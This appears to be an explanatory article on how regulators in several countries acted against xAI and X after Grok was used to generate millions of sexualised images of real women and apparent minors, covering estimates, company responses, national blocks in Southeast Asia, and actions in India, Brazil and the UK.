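# Coordinated enforcement by several national regulators against one uncooperative AI developer

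## Grok's sexualised images and the powers regulators can use

An AI company can release a product in most of the world on a single day, but the authorities that police its harms work country by country, each under its own laws and with little power over offices abroad. In coordinated enforcement, regulators in several countries try to make up for this mismatch by sharing evidence, agreeing on timing, dividing the work or jointly making the same demand of the company. Coordination is most needed when the developer, the company that builds the AI model or product, does not want to comply, because it can otherwise deal with each authority separately and concede only what that authority can compel.

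The main example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also operates inside X, formerly Twitter. From late December 2025, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images, which appeared publicly on X. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that authorities in at least eight countries had confirmed some form of action by 26 January 2026. The authorities acted under different laws and on different schedules.

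### The images

xAI added one-click image editing to Grok on 29 December 2025. Anyone on X could reply to a photograph, tag Grok's account and type an instruction, for example to put the woman in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture in the thread for all to see. The person who gave the instruction was rarely the person who had posted the photograph. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of cases the user who called on Grok was someone other than the original poster. That figure covers every kind of request, ordinary questions included, so it does not measure abuse. It does show how people used the feature: strangers summoned Grok under other people's posts.

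Grok could produce such material before the launch. The technology site TechSpot reported that xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) describes an image from 28 December of two girls, apparently aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. The source for that incident is unusual, an "apology" that Grok generated at a user's request, and xAI stayed silent for days.

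The number of images Grok posted jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

The most widely quoted estimate of how many Grok images were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days from 29 December. An AI tool sorted the sample, and Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* also mentions manual review. The centre classed 12,995 images as sexualised, about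 65%, and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. Scaling these counts up to the full total gives estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

In a random sample of that size, the sampling error on the three million estimate is only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures, which gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

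The CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised images included any picture of a person in a sexual position, underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. The CCDH did not consider the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so it could not distinguish altered photographs of real people from figures that Grok had invented. The estimate is therefore not a count of non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of a real person, real or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. It also leaves out images made privately in the Grok app or on its website, because the sample included only public posts on X.

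The figure of 23,000 needs similar care. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats it as a minimum and calls the images child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video that sexualise a child, which most countries' criminal law bans. The paper goes further than the CCDH's data, which the centre extrapolated using its own definition. The Jerusalem Post quotes Musk as saying he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. His statement and the CCDH's estimate can both be true, because the CCDH did not require nudity. Some criminal laws, including Britain's, do not require it either.

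The New York Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. Bouchaud found people in minimal attire in 53% of a separate collection of 20,000 images. A manual check for children found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. At that rate, there would be about 7,000 such images in the CCDH's period, though Bouchaud's collection ended on 1 January, before most of the images were generated. These counts suggest that Grok produced millions of sexualised images, and at least several thousand of apparent minors. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

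Removal was slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X.

### What xAI and X changed, and whom they blamed

X first responded in early January by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", which in practice meant removing the material, permanently suspending the account and cooperating with the police. Journalists who asked about the problem received what looked like an automated reply, "legacy media lies", according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

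On 8 January (some accounts give the 9th), X limited Grok's image tools to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images. Paying subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and the news site Futurism noted that Grok's web version still did so for free.

On 14 January, X announced broader restrictions. It said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It also said it would geoblock the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Geoblocking disables a function based on the user's location, so this protection depended on each country's law and X's reading of it. Both measures applied to Grok on X, while the standalone app and the website continued to produce sexual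 images in private.

The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that even the restriction on X was not yet working. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok.

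X also punished users. Replying to a warning from the Indian government, it reported blocking over 3,500 pieces of content and deleting more than 600 accounts. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. When the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies that November, the company again replied that people who try to create such material should be prosecuted. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the Virginia complaint, which instead argues that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature."

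The company's position has some merit, since the user picks the victim and supplies the intent, and the same editing tool has plenty of harmless uses. The comparison with uploading is much weaker, because an uploader already has the illegal picture, while Grok makes one on the company's machines from a user's sentence and an ordinary photograph, then posts it under the company's own account. Many countries shield platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is far from obvious that this protection should cover what a platform's own chatbot makes. Indian officials raised this point when they said that X risked losing its legal protection. Output also fell sharply as soon as X restricted the tool in January, which is evidence against holding only users responsible.

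### Who owns and runs what

xAI builds Grok. X Corp, an American company, runs the platform, meaning the online service through which most people met Grok's images. In the European Union the provider of X is an Irish company in Dublin, X Internet Unlimited Company. xAI bought X in March 2025 in a $33 billion all-stock deal, and by early February 2026 xAI had itself become a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, as Fortune (2026) recounts. So in the middle of the affair the developer and the platform both acquired a new parent. Names changed as well. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, and in October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

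SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) shows that Musk still controlled the company, a Texas corporation, with 84.3% of the votes in June 2026. Other shareholders who might prefer a quiet settlement with regulators cannot force one.

What a regulator can order depends on which of these companies the law covers. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms. On 26 January the European Commission opened a case about whether X had assessed the risks of building Grok into its service. That case covers Grok on X, but it is poorly suited to dealing with Grok's separate app, where the undressing continued after 14 January.

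Privacy law applies to the handling of personal data, so it can cover the developer as well as the platform. Canada's Privacy Commissioner added xAI to an existing investigation of X for this reason. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with its main European office in Dublin deals chiefly with the Irish authority, while one with no European office must answer to each national authority that opens a case. Brazilian agencies sent their warning directly to xAI, and an Amsterdam court later issued an injunction against the company.

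Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. A 10% ceiling would be almost $1.9 billion if a regulator may count the whole SpaceX group's revenue, but far lower if it may count only that of the company that provides X.

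The merger may also have given governments more to withhold, because SpaceX needs foreign licences for its Starlink satellite service. In a filing before its share sale, SpaceX warned investors that inquiries into Grok's images could cause it to lose "access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the warning referred to markets for all of SpaceX or for xAI alone.

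### The powers, from a phone call to a trial

No authority has every power in the table below, and the details differ by country. The times are approximate, and a company can lengthen most of them by contesting enforcement.

| Power | What the authority does | What it needs | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Asks the company to explain or fix a problem | Someone at the company who answers | Days |
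| Information request | Demands documents or answers, with penalties for refusal or false answers | A statute that covers the company | Days or weeks, longer with follow-up questions |
| Retention order | Orders the company to keep documents that an investigation may need | A statute that covers the company, and little proof | Immediate effect, often for months |
| Inspection | Sends officials to search premises or examine systems | A formal decision, often a warrant, and premises within reach | Weeks to prepare, months to analyse |
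| Interim measure | Imposes a binding order before the investigation ends | Signs of a breach, and serious harm that cannot wait | Weeks to months |
| Periodic penalty | Adds a sum for each day of disobedience | An existing order and proof that the company is disobeying it | Grows daily; collection may take years |
| Fine | Punishes a breach | A finished investigation, usually with preliminary findings and a chance to reply | One year to several, then appeals |
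| Access blocking | Makes internet providers or app stores cut the service off in one country | A government order in some countries, a court order in others | Days by government order, months through a court |
| Criminal charge | Puts the company or its managers on trial | Proof of a crime, often with evidence from abroad | Years |

These powers are ordered by force, which does not determine how quickly regulators can use them. Malaysia blocked Grok, then restored access after X added safety measures, all before the European Commission opened its case. A ministry that can order a block needs very little from the company because the order goes to local internet providers. Imposing a fine requires extensive evidence, much of it held by the company under investigation, and collecting the fine requires assets that the state can seize.

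An unwilling developer can most easily resist the powers in the middle of the table. Inspections work against the Dublin company, but much less well against an American one with no premises in the country. If the evidence is abroad, prosecutors have to rely on mutual legal assistance, a formal request to another state's justice authorities, which may be slow or unwelcome. Information requests reach further on paper, but how much a regulator learns from one depends on how fully the company replies. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which had no formal proceedings open in January, used a request to ask X what safeguards it had.

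### What counts as uncooperative

Motives are hard to prove, and "uncooperative" is an easy word for an angry official to use. Conduct leaves a record. A developer is uncooperative towards a particular authority if it does any of the following:

- misses the deadline of a binding demand
- answers only part of what the authority asked
- announces a fix that leaves the same harm available by another route
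- fails to appear when the authority summons it
- challenges an order in court and meanwhile disobeys it, although no court has suspended it

A company can defend itself lawfully without being uncooperative. It may appeal, ask a judge to suspend an order, argue that a statute does not cover it, withhold confidential legal advice or complain loudly in public. Court challenges therefore count as non-cooperation only in the combination above, and the useful test is whether the company obeys while it argues. Criminal cases need extra care because a suspect may have a right to stay silent.

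Some of the conduct in the Grok case clearly meets the definition of uncooperative. Indian officials were reportedly dissatisfied with X's reply because it lacked specific action on the underlying failures, so it counts as an incomplete answer. The restriction of 14 January was a partial fix, as the app showed. In April 2026 Musk did not appear when French prosecutors summoned him. Other episodes don't meet the definition, though they look bad. The reply "Legacy media lies" was rude, but X did not have to answer the press. Musk's 2023 suit against the CCDH over an earlier study of hate speech was lawful, even if it discouraged other researchers from collecting data from X. A court dismissed the suit, and Musk appealed.

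Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked research by the group AlgorithmWatch into sexual images on the platform. Blocking research counts as non-cooperation where the law requires a platform to give researchers access, as the DSA does under certain conditions. Elsewhere, it is a company's choice about its own service.

The label "uncooperative" also has to apply to one authority at a time, because X satisfied Malaysia's regulator in the same month that it dissatisfied India's. Partial fixes are the hardest item to establish. A missed deadline is clear from the date, but to identify a partial fix, someone has to retest every version of the product from the right country after the fix is announced. In January, journalists and nonprofits did most of this testing. Ofcom later ran its own tests of Grok.

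## Blocking Grok or threatening to: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, India and Brazil

The first governments to block Grok were those whose ministries and telecoms regulators could order local internet providers to do so without going to court. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked it between 10 and 16 January 2026. India threatened to remove X's legal protection and Brazil threatened X with penalties, but neither blocked Grok.

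### Three blocks in Southeast Asia

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced an investigation on 7 January and suspended access to the Grok app three days later. Indonesia was the first country to do so, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) gives the legal basis as Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation, which requires private online services to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. Under the broad word "facilitate", the ministry did not need to show that xAI knew about any particular image.

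By 14 January the ministry had summoned X's representatives, who promised changes to moderation. The ministry kept the block in place, and its terms for lifting it included formal registration as an electronic system provider, Jahangir reports. Indonesia requires online services in general to register, and registered services must meet its deadlines for removing content and its demands for data. In July 2022 it blocked PayPal, Steam and Yahoo for failing to register. OpenAI had registered, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026), while Grok was still blocked on 27 January. In early February the ministry restored access "conditionally", citing a written commitment from X Corp with concrete steps to prevent misuse, AFP reported. It kept the option of suspending Grok again. It is unclear whether xAI had registered by then.

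Malaysia's communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), first sent notices to X Corp and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It demanded safeguards against content that breaks Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which covers obscene and offensive material online. X replied on 7 and 9 January. According to The Star's *No Grok for now, says MCMC* (2026), the regulator said the replies "relied primarily on user-initiated reporting mechanisms" and ignored the risks in the tool's design. The objection is fair, because by the time a woman finds and reports a picture of herself, Grok has already made and posted it. The MCMC restricted access to Grok on 11 January.

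On 21 January, officials met representatives of X, and two days later the MCMC lifted the restriction. The MCMC said it did so because X "has confirmed" the required security measures, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

The Philippines announced its ban on Grok on 15 January, and internet providers cut off access the next day. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the government treated Grok's undressing function as a cybercrime and classed it as online sexual abuse of children. FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* quotes the information and communications secretary, Henry Aguda, as saying that people were using Grok for child pornography and that the government could not delay. The National Telecommunications Commission then ordered providers to block Grok.

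The Philippine ban on Grok lasted five days. xAI contacted the country's cybercrime centre and said that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). The government lifted the ban on 21 January after several agencies assessed Grok's technology, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026).

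### What a block cuts off

Governments mostly block websites through internet providers, and the simplest method is to block domain names. When someone types a web address, their device asks a directory (DNS) server, usually run by their provider, for the site's numerical address. The government gives providers a list of banned domain names, and for those names the server returns nothing or sends the user to a warning page. A user can get around this in a few minutes by switching to a public DNS server, such as Google's.

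Providers can also drop all traffic to the site's numerical address, but large sites often share addresses with unrelated ones, so this blocks those sites too. Or they can look for the site's name, which is usually unencrypted at the start of each encrypted connection, and cut the connection there. A virtual private network (VPN) gets past all of these methods by sending the user's traffic through an encrypted link to a server abroad, so the local provider sees only the link. App stores can remove an app from one country's store, but copies already installed stay on people's phones.

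None of these methods can block Grok inside X without blocking all of X. A provider can see that a customer is connected to X, but encryption hides what the customer does there. Only X can switch off Grok inside X for one country.

The blocks in the Philippines and Indonesia had this gap. In the Philippines, the Grok website and stand-alone platform became inaccessible while Grok on X still worked, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI*. Nusantara Notes' *Grok blocked* (2026) gives a first-hand account of still being able to use Grok within X after Indonesia's order. Malaysia's case is less clear. The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026) describes a restriction on the Grok application "on the X platform", and if that is accurate, X must have helped to impose it.

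Because of the gap, Indonesia's block at first missed its main target, the flood of images on X, which stayed accessible. After X restricted Grok's public replies on 14 January, the stand-alone app and website were where people could still use Grok to undress strangers in images, and the Indonesian and Philippine blocks covered both. The Philippine ban was better aimed than Indonesia's had been on its first day, although it came after X had announced its fix.

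The evidence on how much the blocks reduced use of Grok is anecdotal. Filipino users reported on 16 January that they could not connect through local providers, so the order had some effect. These reports don't show how many people turned to a VPN or used Grok on X instead.

### India's threat to X's legal protection

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects online services from liability for what their users post, provided the services take due care. On 2 January the IT ministry sent X a notice about Grok and reminded it of this condition. Without the protection, X could face lawsuits and prosecutions over individual posts.

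This threat works more slowly than a block. A ministry can declare that a platform has lost its protection, but the loss affects the platform only when courts allow particular claims to go ahead. The threat may also have mattered less for Grok, if the protection never covered pictures made by X's own chatbot.

The notice gave X 72 hours to report what it had done. The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology Orders X to Remove Obscene Content* lists the contents that the ministry wanted:

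- technical and organisational measures for Grok
- the role of X's chief compliance officer
- action against offending posts and accounts
- a way of meeting the legal duty to report certain crimes

X asked for two more days, which the ministry granted, and sent a long reply on 7 January describing its existing policies. According to Tech Policy Press' *India Cautiously Locks Horns With X Over Grok Undressing Controversy*, the government found that the reply lacked details of removals, a summary of enforcement over Grok and a plan for future safeguards.

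After the ministry asked again, X reported the roughly 3,500 blocked items and over 600 deleted accounts that left officials dissatisfied. The Hitavada's *X accepts mistake, removes 600 accounts; assures compliance* (2026) reports that government sources said on 11 January that X had also accepted its mistake and promised to obey Indian law. The exact wording of the admission is unknown because unnamed officials relayed it.

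The figures help to explain the dissatisfaction. They count posts and accounts that X dealt with after the harm, and don't show whether Grok would refuse the next request. They are also small, as the 3,500 items equal about 0.1% of the three million sexualised images the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated. The comparison is rough, because that estimate was worldwide and X may have counted only what it blocked in India.

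### Brazil's joint demand and what followed

In early January, Brazil's ruling party, the congresswoman Érika Hilton and the consumer group Idec asked federal prosecutors to investigate Grok and suspend it. X's subsidiary, X Brasil, wrote to the justice ministry that Grok's account was like "any other user account on the platform". The ministry's digital rights office replied that X had released a service with a design defect, and it recommended that several agencies act together. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) traces this correspondence.

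On 20 January, Brazil's federal prosecutors' office (MPF), national consumer secretariat (Senacon) and data protection authority (ANPD) issued a joint recommendation to X Brasil. They asked it to stop Grok at once, in every version and subscription plan, from making sexualised images of children or of identifiable adults without their consent. The recommendation allowed 30 days only for procedures to find and delete images that were already on X. The agencies also wanted monthly reports, a complaints channel and a written assessment of the privacy risks, and they gave X Brasil until 27 January to respond. News reports wrongly described the recommendation as an order giving xAI 30 days to stop the images.

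Acting jointly let the agencies combine their laws. Under consumer law, X was the supplier of an unsafe service, data protection law covered the use of people's photographs, and the prosecutors could take the matter to court. The agencies also argued that X's protection from liability for third-party content probably did not apply, since X, through Grok, was a co-author of the images. Their recommendation was not binding, but it cited Article 12 of Brazil's internet law, under which penalties range from a warning to a fine, suspension or ban.

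X Brasil replied on 27 January that xAI ran the Grok account and that X Brasil had no technical or legal means to intervene. It nonetheless reported in the same letter that X had removed 5,300 posts, suspended 730 accounts and, on 20 January, introduced "comprehensive technical solutions" to block non-consensual images of real people worldwide. This was six days after X had publicly announced its restrictions, which suggests that the earlier fix was incomplete.

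The argument about separate companies had come up in Brazil before. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended X across the country after Musk refused to obey an order to suspend accounts, and it used Starlink's bank accounts to pay X's fines. The agencies handling the Grok case also rejected the argument. On 11 February they found X's measures insufficient, partly because their own preliminary tests still produced sexualised images. The ANPD and Senacon made their main request an order and gave X five business days to document its fixes, while the MPF required monthly reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). Dias adds that the authorities raised the possibility of daily fines.

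The case then slowed. In April, *Brazil's probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that X's evidence consisted largely of its own declarations. In August X filed a compliance plan for Brazil's elections that still called Grok's developer a separate company (X, 2026), although SpaceX had owned both since February. By November Brazil had widened its attention to AI platforms in general. *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that the ANPD, the justice ministry and the federal police were checking the platforms' safeguards against sexual images of children.

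### Did blocking change Grok?

The blocks cannot have prompted xAI to limit Grok's image tools to paying users on 8 January, because no country blocked Grok until two days later. They may have contributed to the broader restrictions of 14 January, which came four days after Indonesia's block and three days after Malaysia's. But Ofcom had opened its investigation on 12 January, India was pressing for details, and the European Commission had publicly condemned the images. Any or all of these pressures could have prompted the decision.

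X's promise to geoblock such images where they were illegal does suggest that national governments mattered, since blocking Grok is about as clear a notice of illegality as a government can give. X did not name the countries, as Reuters' *Musk’s X investigated by EU over Grok sexualised images after public outcry* (2026) reports, so it is hard to check whether the blocks affected the list.

The best evidence that a block produced a change comes from the Philippines. While the ban was in force, xAI offered to modify Grok for that market, and its promises included the "total exclusion of pornographic content", as quoted by AFP. The evidence from Malaysia is weaker. Two notices there had led to little beyond a reporting system, while twelve days of blocking led to a meeting and confirmation that new safeguards were in place.

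However, India and Brazil won concessions without blocking anything. If X told Brazil the truth about its worldwide fix of 20 January, most of what Malaysia and the Philippines obtained was already coming to every country. It is also doubtful that the fix worked. In mid-January and again on 27 and 28 January, six Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Dias reports that Grok produced them in 29 of 43 attempts. The investigation that IBTimes UK described in June also found explicit material still on Grok.

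The blocks probably got governments a quicker and more serious hearing. They are much less likely to have made a lasting difference to what Grok would produce. Running the same prompts from Manila and from a country that never blocked Grok would be a good test, if repeated after the news coverage had faded.

### The case against blocking

A block affects everyone who uses the service. Indonesians who asked Grok ordinary questions on its website lost access for about three weeks, though probably few of them had anything to do with the images.

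A second objection is that blocking Grok sets a precedent for censoring other content. *MCMC temporarily bans Grok over harmful AI-generated content; Musk decries 'censorship'* (2026), a news story on the blog oliviamiwil, reports that Musk complained of censorship. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but there are other grounds for the worry. Indonesia's ministry blocked 2,737,962 items in 2025, about three quarters of them linked to online gambling, and a blocking system of that size can be used against other content. Malaysian prosecutors have used Section 233 against satirists. In India, X and Instagram have withheld posts that mock Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

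The terms for lifting a block can also go well beyond the harm that prompted it. Malaysia and Indonesia both have strict rules on pornography in general (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). The Philippine promise covered all pornography, including fictional scenes involving no real person. Registration in Indonesia would give the ministry leverage over Grok on subjects unrelated to deepfakes.

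Defenders of the blocks can answer much of this. RSIS describes the three measures as conditional and corrective, with access to be restored once xAI and X complied. Malaysia acted only after two notices, all three blocks ended within about a month, and users could turn to other chatbots meanwhile. Delay also harms people, most of whom never chose to use Grok. At the rate of early January, each week of delay meant well over a million more sexualised images.

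That is a strong answer for a short block on a narrow target, but a weaker one on who checks the government. In all three countries the executive imposed the block, judged the company's fix and decided when to restore access. In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to ask a court before it can restrict a service. Publishing each order with an expiry date and having the fix tested independently would meet part of the objection without much delay.

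The type of service also matters. In August 2026 Brazil's justice ministry asked for a block on 80 sites with AI tools for making fake nudes, according to Correio do Povo's *Ministério pede bloqueio de 80 sites que têm ferramentas de IA*. Blocking sites like those removes little lawful use, while blocking Grok removes a great deal and blocking X far more. On 10 January only a block on the whole of X could have kept Grok's public images from Indonesian users, and none of the three governments tried that.

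## United Kingdom: the Ofcom and Information Commissioner investigations

Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. It could not block a service itself, as the governments in Jakarta and Manila did, because in Britain only a court can make internet providers do that. Three weeks after Ofcom opened its investigation, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, opened a case against X and xAI. Ofcom's case was still open in early December 2026, and the ICO's was still under way when the office last reported on it in October.

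### Ofcom's first weeks

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026 and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X answered in time. xAI replied separately the same day, and Ofcom asked xAI for urgent clarification. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X Internet Unlimited Company, the Dublin company that provides X.

In its announcement, Ofcom (2026) set out the duties that X may have broken. A platform has to:

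- assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, and update that assessment before any significant change to the service
- take proportionate steps to keep "priority" illegal content, which includes CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery, away from UK users
- remove illegal content quickly once it knows about it
- have regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law
- assess the risks to children, and use highly effective age checks to keep them away from pornography

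These duties concern X's systems, so Ofcom has to show that X's risk assessment or safeguards fell short. Finding illegal images on X would not be enough to win the case, and Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to take down. The duties protect only people in the UK, so X could satisfy Ofcom by switching off the undressing function there and leaving it on elsewhere.

The duty to update the risk assessment looks like Ofcom's best chance of a clear finding, because X either assessed the one-click image editing of 29 December beforehand or did not. Outsiders can't check which. When a member of the public asked whether X had ever submitted its assessment of illegal content, Ofcom replied that the law barred it from answering (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It withheld its January correspondence with X on the same ground. Companies must complete the assessment but need not submit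 it unless Ofcom asks. The day after the case opened, Figueiredo and Hersey (2026), in *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace*, predicted trouble on this point because the Act relies heavily on risk assessments and the public learns little about what becomes of them.

When X announced its restrictions on Grok in mid-January, Ofcom welcomed them but continued its investigation. The week after opening the case, it sent X the first of a series of binding information requests. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced on 17 February that its researchers would spend February and March running a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom had not reported any results from the audit when it updated the case in October.

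### From information notice to fine

Ofcom starts an investigation under the Online Safety Act by sending the company information notices. The company must answer them accurately, completely and on time, or Ofcom can fine it. If the evidence gives Ofcom reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken a duty, Ofcom issues a provisional notice of contravention, which sets out the suspected breach and the evidence for it. The company can reply in full before Ofcom makes a final decision. In that decision, Ofcom can order specific steps to fix the breach, impose a fine, or both. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

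Ofcom's investigation of X was still at the information stage on 2 December, when the public record of the case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), showed no provisional notice. Ofcom had said in February that such investigations typically take months, and it defended the pace by arguing that a fair process makes its decisions "stick". This argument has some merit, since a company with X's resources will probably appeal against any large fine. But the women in the pictures needed protection in January, and a sound decision a year or two later does little for them.

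The ceiling on fines is £18 million or 10% of "qualifying worldwide revenue". Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has challenged how Ofcom calculates revenue for fees and fines. Figueiredo (2026), in *Meta's UK online safety fee challenge set for October; interventions accepted*, reports that Epic Games and the technology trade group CCIA supported Meta's argument that only UK revenue should count, while the child protection group 5Rights supported Ofcom. The High Court's order in *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom* (2026), which appears to concern the same case, shows that the judge wanted to hear it earlier than the original dates in late November. If the court accepted Meta's argument, the ceiling for X would depend on its British revenue alone, and the potential fine of almost $1.9 billion on the SpaceX group would no longer be possible.

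### The court orders Ofcom has not sought

Ofcom cannot impose an interim measure itself. It has to ask a court for what it calls "business disruption measures", of which there are two kinds. A service restriction order requires other businesses, such as payment providers and advertisers, to stop dealing with the platform. The harsher access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to cut off the service in the UK.

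To get a full order, Ofcom normally has to show that a company is still in breach and has defied a final decision or is likely to defy one. It can apply earlier if the risk of harm is serious enough. Each kind of order also has an interim version, for which Ofcom only has to show that a breach is likely and that the harm is too grave to wait for proof. The court can grant any of these orders only if it finds the order appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

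The law therefore allowed Ofcom to go to court in January, but Ofcom had made no application by 2 December. It has never given a reason specific to X. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) described the obstacles in general terms, saying that the legal bar is high, that it must first follow a set process, and that blocking a site could seriously damage freedom of expression.

The facts of the case probably mattered as much. X replied by Ofcom's deadline and restricted Grok's public account two days after the investigation opened. That made it much harder to argue that the breach on X was both serious and continuing, even though people could still make the images elsewhere. A block on X would also have removed a great deal of lawful use. Ofcom has been readier to threaten a smaller provider, though in that case it had issued a provisional decision, which it has never done for X. It warned the provider,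 which ran a suicide forum, that if the breach continued it was prepared to apply to a court soon after the time to respond to that decision ran out.

A service restriction order would have been milder, because people could have kept reading X while it lost its income from Britain. For several days in January, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users, so the threat of losing its payment providers would have been well targeted. It is doubtful that a judge would have granted the order after X withdrew the feature.

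Ofcom faced political pressure from two directions. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, urged it to finish quickly. Sky News' *Ofcom investigating X* (2026) quotes a politician who disliked the Grok feature but feared that regulators would end up "suppressing Grok and further suppressing free speech".

### Why the Grok app fell outside Ofcom's case

On 3 February Ofcom announced that it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers three kinds of service: those where users encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases to answer them, and it can't generate pornography.

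The Act's rules on pornography apply to standalone Grok because it can generate pornography, but they require only highly effective age checks. The duties on illegal content cover AI images that users share with each other on the service or come across through search, but not an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet.

Suppose a man wants a nude picture of a colleague. If he asks Grok for it under her post on X, other users can see the result, and X's duties on illegal content apply. If he makes the same picture in the Grok app and keeps it on his phone, those duties don't apply to xAI, which at most has to check that he is over 18. If he then uploads the picture to a social network, that network has to deal with it, but xAI still has no duty under the Act for having made it.

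Ofcom said it was still demanding answers from xAI and was considering an investigation into whether Grok's age checks met the rules on pornography. Digital Policy Alert's summary, that Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction, is broader than what Ofcom said. Ofcom has used this route against other AI services. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* reports that in January Ofcom began investigating Novi Ltd, which runs the generative AI service Joi.com, as part of a wider programme on age checks. Ofcom had also already fined an AI "nudification" site, which turns photographs of clothed people into nudes, for weak age checks. This part of the Act fits the harm poorly, because better age checks would have kept children off the site but still let adults make nude images of anyone they chose.

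### New offences and plans for chatbots

British criminal law already covered much of what people did with Grok. Possessing an intimate or sexual image of a child is a crime, even if the image is artificial. So is sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate image of an adult without consent, including an AI image. The Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 contained a new offence of creating or requesting such an image of an adult, but the government did not bring it into force until 6 February 2026, after the Grok trend had begun.

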